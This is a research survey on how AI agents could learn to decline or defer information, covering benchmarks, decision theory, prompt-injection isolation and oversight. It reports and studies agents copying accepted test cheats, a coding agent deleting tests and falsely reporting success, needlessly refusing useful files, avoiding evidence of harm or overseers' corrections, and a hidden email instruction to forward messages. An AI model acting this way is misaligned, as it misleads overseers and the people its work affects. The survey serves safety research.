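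Newer models aren't always less likely to copy cheats. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain these results, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

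*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) shows that training with rewards can make an agent pursue a visible score or balance at the expense of its real task, even if that number is accurate.

### Training on accounts of AI misbehaviour

Language models learn from text that includes many accounts of AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. These accounts could make a model behave worse if it learns from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

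In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a small model from scratch. They used ordinary web text for the first and removed most discussion of AI for the second. For the third, they added invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and for the fourth, invented documents in which AI systems behaved well. The invented documents made up about 1% of the text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in a series of scenarios. One action was always misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted. For example, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI that designed it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

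| Training text | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to have made the models behave worse, but the extra stories of bad behaviour had an effect only in scenarios similar to the stories. A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so some of the higher rates may partly reflect guessing.

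All four models then received the same further training in being helpful and safe. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added stories of good behaviour. The model with added stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, so the stories did no lasting harm in this case.

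These results provide little evidence about true information, because Tice and colleagues made up the documents they added, and the text they removed mixed real research with predictions and fiction, including stories about characters like HAL 9000. A 2025 paper on reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues provides some evidence about factual text. In a passage quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), they report signs that earlier AI safety papers had influenced their model's behaviour in some tests. They also suspect that models learn from their training text to associate cheating with other misbehaviour, so that a model that learns to cheat starts to misbehave in other ways.

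It is hard to say whether such text works against a model's own goals, because any goals it has come from training. The text harms the model's developers and anyone its behaviour affects. Tice and colleagues tested only one size of model, so it is unclear whether the effect shrinks in larger ones.

Training text can also contain the answers to tests of a model's ability. Leaked answers raise the model's score, so they harm only the people who rely on that score. Tran and Saparov avoided this problem by using papers published after their models' training data ended.

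## How could an AI system learn to decline or defer information?

In most of the previous section's experiments, researchers gave the model text that it could not avoid reading. But AI agents increasingly choose what to search for, which files to open and which messages to read. To choose well, an agent has to judge how much it already knows and whether learning more is worth the effort, and recognise the unusual cases in which learning more would do harm.

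### Knowing what it knows

An agent that can't tell knowledge from guesswork will skip searches it needs and make unnecessary ones. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, reports that language models can sort maths problems by the method that would solve them and, on easier problems, can tell whether a step was correct. But they often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

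Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and lets models decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, but the firm removed some easy questions from the test in October, so the 4% and the 51% aren't strictly comparable.

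A model's hallucination rate doesn't prove whether it knows its limits. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%, and a model that knows its limits can have a high rate if it answers to maximize the test's main score. That score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and doesn't count refusals, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100, 60% confident of another 25 and 20% confident of the remaining 15, and that its confidence is always accurate. If it answers the first 85, it gets 75 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 65. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered 10 of the 25 questions it didn't get right. If it answers only the 60 it is certain of, its hallucination rate drops to zero, but its score falls to 60.

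Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the test, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A harsher penalty for wrong answers would better suit an agent that has to decide when to look something up. If a wrong answer loses w points, the agent should answer from memory only when its confidence is above w/(1 + w), which is 75% if w is 3.

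Newer models don't always decline more readily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions that it has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

A separate system can also warn an agent that it may be wrong. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) says that research on AI metacognition has advanced most in detecting errors. One system it describes flags possible mistakes in how a language model turns maths problems into equations, and asks a more powerful model to correct them. Only 48.8% of the warnings are right, but 87.7% of the final answers are. The false alarms do little damage because they lead only to a second attempt. If the agent instead refused to learn something after every warning, a detector this imprecise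 would make it reject about as many useful facts as harmful ones.

### Deciding whether to search

Developers can teach an agent to search selectively through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. A simple reward for answering questions is

R = C − wF − cN,

where C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, F is 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of searches. The developers choose the penalty for a wrong answer, w, and the price of a search, c. An agent that gives no answer loses only what it spent on searching.

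The table shows the average reward for three kinds of question when w is 1 and c is 0.1.

| Question | Right from memory | Right after one search | Reward without searching | Reward with one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 96% | 98% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar | 40% | 80% | 0 (declines) | 0.50 |
| Search results mislead | 90% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

If the agent would answer with or without a search, searching is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than c/(1 + w), which is five percentage points here. The agent should search for the unfamiliar fact and rely on memory for the familiar one.

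An agent should rely on memory when search results would mislead it, even if searching carries no penalty. Training can therefore teach an agent to avoid some harmful information without anyone explaining the concept. But the training has to include questions where searching misleads it, and the agent has to be able to distinguish them from other questions before it searches. If misleading results come mostly from a certain kind of website, the agent can learn to avoid that kind. Without any such sign, it can only learn how useful searching is on average.

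This reward also can't teach an agent about harms that the reward doesn't measure. Alice, for example, could share her losses with Bob only if she didn't first find out whether she had lost her money. If her training rewarded accurate predictions of her wealth, she would learn to look. To learn not to look, she would need a reward that depended on making the deal, and practice with partners who refused to deal with her once she had looked.

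Shakarian finds very little work on getting AI systems to control their own mental effort, including judging whether a problem is worth continuing with. Johnson and colleagues propose, among other things, a checkpoint that makes an AI system stop when its confidence falls too low, then try again or seek outside verification. This is useful for answering factual questions, but Alice is unsure whether she still has her money, so it would lead her to look and lose the deal. An agent therefore also needs to check whether anyone will treat it differently once it knows.

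### Reasoning about cases where knowing hurts

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent will do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given decision theory recommends, and 130 about which theory a model favours. Random guessing gets 40% of the 407 right.

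In the same year, Nguyen warned in *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* that language models were "quite bad at decision theory". This is no longer true. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), including Nguyen, report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the 407 questions right.

Models do less well on questions that nobody can settle with a calculation or an experiment. An agent will often face such questions when it has to judge whether an unfamiliar fact would harm it. The index combines DTBench with a test of how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts, and a test of whether its opinions are consistent. A consistent model wouldn't, for example, think that two claims are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In August 2026, the best model scored 73.6 on the index, and Cooper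 and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91.

We can know what each decision theory recommends without knowing what an agent will do. The theory a model acts on affects which facts are harmful to it. For example, looking into Newcomb's opaque box harms an evidential agent but not a causal or functional one.

DTBench's questions about attitudes mostly don't distinguish agents that follow evidential decision theory from those that follow functional decision theory. Cooper examined 17 of these questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. The two theories give the same answer on 13 of them. Only two distinguish ordinary evidential reasoning from both its updateless version and functional decision theory, even though this difference determines whether an agent can safely look into the box.

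Training can also change a model's decision theory without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Training compared each attempt with others from the same group.

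Suppose three of a group's four attempts cooperate and one defects. Each cooperating attempt faces two cooperators and one defector, for an average of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The defecting attempt faces three cooperators and gets 2. This is above the group's average of 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. This continues until every copy defects and gets 0, although they would each get 1 if they all cooperated.

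After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from evidential to causal, and two switched the other way. The experiment was designed to make the effect easy to see, and real training would probably push less consistently in one direction. Still, a developer who trains agents to compete with each other might change which facts the agents avoid learning.

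A model's statements about decision theory may also differ from its behavior. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after giving them a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

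Three of the nine models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B, sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable. They always defected when the score was 0%, so two such players could lose the gains from cooperating by learning that they have nothing in common. Kundu and colleagues weren't testing whether information can be harmful, and they ran each condition only ten times, but their results suggest how an experiment could test this. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, and a model that can't tell when a score is meaningless is poorly placed to judge whether it should see it.

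### Keeping the information away from the model

Developers don't have to rely on the model's judgement. They can build the system around it so that some information never arrives.

Developers usually make an AI agent decline or defer information to guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. One defence is to divide the agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and plans the steps, but never reads untrusted text. A reading model handles that text but can't take any actions. Ordinary software passes information between them in a fixed format.

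Suppose a user asks the agent to find a dental appointment in an email and put it in the calendar. The planner sets out three steps: open the latest email from the dentist, find the date and time, and create a calendar entry. The reader opens the email and returns the date and time, and the software rejects any other output. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger, that instruction never reaches the planner.

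This doesn't protect the agent from every trick, since the email could still give a false date. It also keeps out useful information that the developers didn't anticipate. If the dentist writes that the surgery has moved to another town, the planner won't learn that the user needs to leave earlier. The developers could let the reader report a change of address, but every extra kind of message gives an attacker another way to mislead the planner.

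Isolation can also prevent some of the harms in the previous section. An AI judge can score a story without seeing who wrote it, and software can reveal the name after the judge submits its score. An agent that never saw its teammates' code couldn't copy their cheating, but it would also miss an honest teammate's warning about a faulty test.

Isolation might even have saved Alice's deal, because her problem was that she couldn't prove she hadn't looked. If her software had recorded every file she opened, she could have shown Bob the record. He would still have had to trust that the record was complete and that no other copy of the agent had looked on her behalf.

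The weakness of all these designs is that someone has to decide in advance what to keep out. They usually choose by source, since nobody can sort information by its contents without reading it. Johnson and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach, in which an AI system learns how much to trust each source and gives less weight to those that often lead it into errors. Because the system would judge sources by their effects, it could learn to discount one that is accurate but distracting. But it would need reliable feedback about what counts as an error, or it might learn to discount sources that report bad news.

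### Training for unfamiliar cases

In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, Nguyen lists three options, ordered from most valuable to most technically feasible. Developers could prepare AI systems to reason about difficult philosophical questions in general, improve their reasoning about particular subjects such as harmful information, or steer them directly towards certain views. Nguyen considers steering a possible last resort because nobody knows which decision theory is correct.

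Nguyen suggests exposing AI systems to strange, high-stakes problems during training as general preparation. A system that first encounters such a problem while doing real work may react unpredictably, whereas in training, developers can observe and correct its reaction. Nguyen concedes that this exposure might make a system harder to control.

Nguyen also suggests training AI systems to recognise subjects where data are scarce and judgement depends heavily on intuition, and to defer to humans, perhaps particular people, on those subjects. Harmful information is often such a subject, because an agent may face only one negotiation of a given kind and never find out how the alternative would have gone.

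An agent that defers to people about whether to learn a fact should describe the kind of fact, how learning it might do harm and what the agent would lose by waiting. If it sends them the fact itself, they will already have learned it by the time they decide. The agent also has to notice the problem early enough to give them time to think.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that experience alone will teach an AI system to manage its own thinking, because training usually rewards the output and not the reasoning behind it. They propose first training the model to identify the right strategy, such as admitting that it doesn't know, and then training it to carry that strategy out. Alternatively, developers could have the model state its strategy and reward the model only if both the strategy and the output are right.

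Applied to harmful information, this approach would give a model credit for leaving Alice's file closed only if the model said that Bob would refuse to share with someone who had looked. A model that left the file closed because it thought the file was irrelevant would get no credit. This should help the model apply the lesson to cases that look different. But Johnson and his co-authors also note that models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. A model could learn to recite the approved reason while relying on a simpler cue, such as the word "negotiation".

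Some writers use "wisdom" to mean managing problems that have no straightforward solution, partly by knowing one's limits and considering other points of view. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a prize-winning entry in a 2024 essay competition, uses the word to mean good intuition and argues against building it into AI systems yet. Its example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part suggests promising moves almost instantly, and another works through how the game might continue. The suggestions are often excellent, but AlphaGo can't explain them. The essay argues that people should want early advanced AI to reason in steps they can check, and should supply the moral intuitions themselves.

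Part of this disagreement is about words, since knowing one's limits doesn't have to be a mysterious intuition. But the essay's concern applies especially to an agent that declines information. A person can read what the agent read and form their own view of its intuition, but if the agent refuses to read something on a hunch, there may be nothing to check. An agent that declines information should therefore have to name the harm it expects, which is also the first step in the decision procedure for people.

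Johnson and colleagues reply to worries about wise AI by comparing it with the status quo, in which developers rapidly make AI more capable but not wiser. They think trying to make AI humbler and more adaptable is clearly better. That may be right, but developers could also choose careful reasoning that people can follow, as the essay recommends. This looks like the safer choice for decisions about harmful information.

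### A test with paired tasks

A good test would have to catch both an agent that looks at information when it shouldn't and one that refuses to look when it should. Researchers could write pairs of tasks that differ only in a detail that determines whether looking helps or hurts.

Suppose an agent works for a merchant whose ship has been through a storm, and a file records whether the ship survived. The agent can open the file now, open it later, or leave it closed. In one task, the merchant hasn't yet bought insurance, and the insurer can see whether the agent has opened the file and will refuse to insure the ship if the agent has. The agent should therefore wait until the merchant has signed the policy. In the other task, the merchant is already insured and can send help if the ship is in trouble, so the agent should open the file at once.

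Each agent would get two error rates: how often it looks when looking hurts, and how often it fails to look when looking helps. An agent that always looks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one that never looks gets the reverse. Both agents' rates average to 50%, but the one that always looks would do better in ordinary work, where harmful facts are rare.

Suppose one file in a thousand is harmful, and opening it does 30 units of harm, while opening any other file gives 1 unit of benefit. Compared with perfect choices, an agent that opens everything loses 30 units per thousand files. An agent that avoids 85% of harmful files but also refuses 40% of useful ones loses 0.15 × 30 + 0.4 × 999, or about 404. To do better than opening everything, it would have to refuse fewer than about 2.6% of the useful files. Training on an equal mix of helpful and harmful cases could therefore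 produce an agent that passes the test but is far too cautious in actual use.

Researchers could check their labels by running each model many times with and without the fact. A distracting document that hurts a weak model may help a stronger one, so the right answer may differ between models. Researchers should also test a model by giving it a real choice within a longer task. If they asked it whether it should open the file, the model would learn from the question that there is something to consider.

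Johnson and colleagues also advise researchers to change the details of famous puzzles while keeping the structure, because the originals are probably in models' training data. They recommend assessing a model's reasoning as well as its choice, since it can make the right choice for a bad reason.

Neither AA-Omniscience nor DTBench tests this. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers and gives no credit for unnecessary refusals, but it concerns whether to answer, not whether to look. DTBench tests whether a model understands a problem described to it. Shakarian says that research on AI metacognition in general needs new datasets and benchmarks.

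### An AI that looks away

An AI system that can refuse information might avoid evidence that its work is hurting someone, or an instruction to stop. It might do this because training rewarded it, without any wish to deceive.

Suppose an agent prepares documents for publication, and 2% of them contain someone's medical details. Publishing one of these does harm worth 20. A check that always finds such details takes effort worth 0.1, so its net benefit is 0.02 × 20 − 0.1 = 0.3 per document. But if the agent's reward is the number of documents it publishes minus the effort spent on checks, it will learn not to check. The search penalty in the earlier formula creates the same incentive if the rest of the reward leaves out harm to other people.

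*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to clean up a project. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but nobody will notice when the code breaks. Chang compares this to taking painkillers for an injury without finding out what is wrong. An agent that refused to read the test results would do similar damage, and it would be harder to detect because the project would look unchanged.

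Chang proposes a layer of control above the part of an AI system that pursues its goals. Before the system acts, this layer would have to consider how far ahead the consequences reach, who they affect and whether anyone can undo them. It would record its decisions and refer hard cases to people. Chang's paper doesn't test this idea, but its questions are useful for judging a refusal to learn. For example, Bob's deal may close tomorrow, while a patient's allergy matters for every future prescription. Whether the consequences can be undone matters for both choices, because an agent can't unlearn a fact and may be unable to reverse what it does without knowing it.

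Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would change his mind. Chang concludes from this example that a system should sometimes refuse to revise its values if it can foresee that something will corrupt its later judgement. An AI system could misuse this argument by treating its developers' corrections like the sirens' song. Chang would leave changes to the system's values under human control. The agent shouldn't decide which messages from its overseers are dangerous to read.

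The first safeguard is for the agent to learn by default and refuse only if it can name a specific harm. In the calculation for the thousand files, even a modest rate of unnecessary refusals does more damage than opening everything. The agent should not be able to refuse some kinds of information: its instructions, corrections from the people responsible for it, and evidence that its work may be harming someone. If it has a good reason not to see such evidence, for example as a blind reviewer, it should make sure that someone else does.

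The agent should also record each refusal in a log it doesn't control, because otherwise it could delete an embarrassing entry. Some refusals reveal information, so the other side in a negotiation may need to be shown less of the log than the agent's overseers are.

People can then review the refusals. A reviewer can often read a fact safely even if the agent can't, because many of these facts harm only someone making a particular decision. But reviewing a small random sample isn't enough. If an agent refuses 1,000 files and ten of them contain evidence of serious harm, a reviewer who opens 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of finding one of the ten. Opening 300 raises the chance to about 97%. Reviewers would do better to start with files that concern other people's safety and use another AI system to read the rest.

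Developers can also check an agent's motives in a way that is rarely possible with people. They can give identical copies of the agent the same unopened report on its work, telling some that the report is probably favourable and others that it probably describes damage. If only the copies expecting a favourable report open it, any reason the others give for leaving it closed is probably an excuse.
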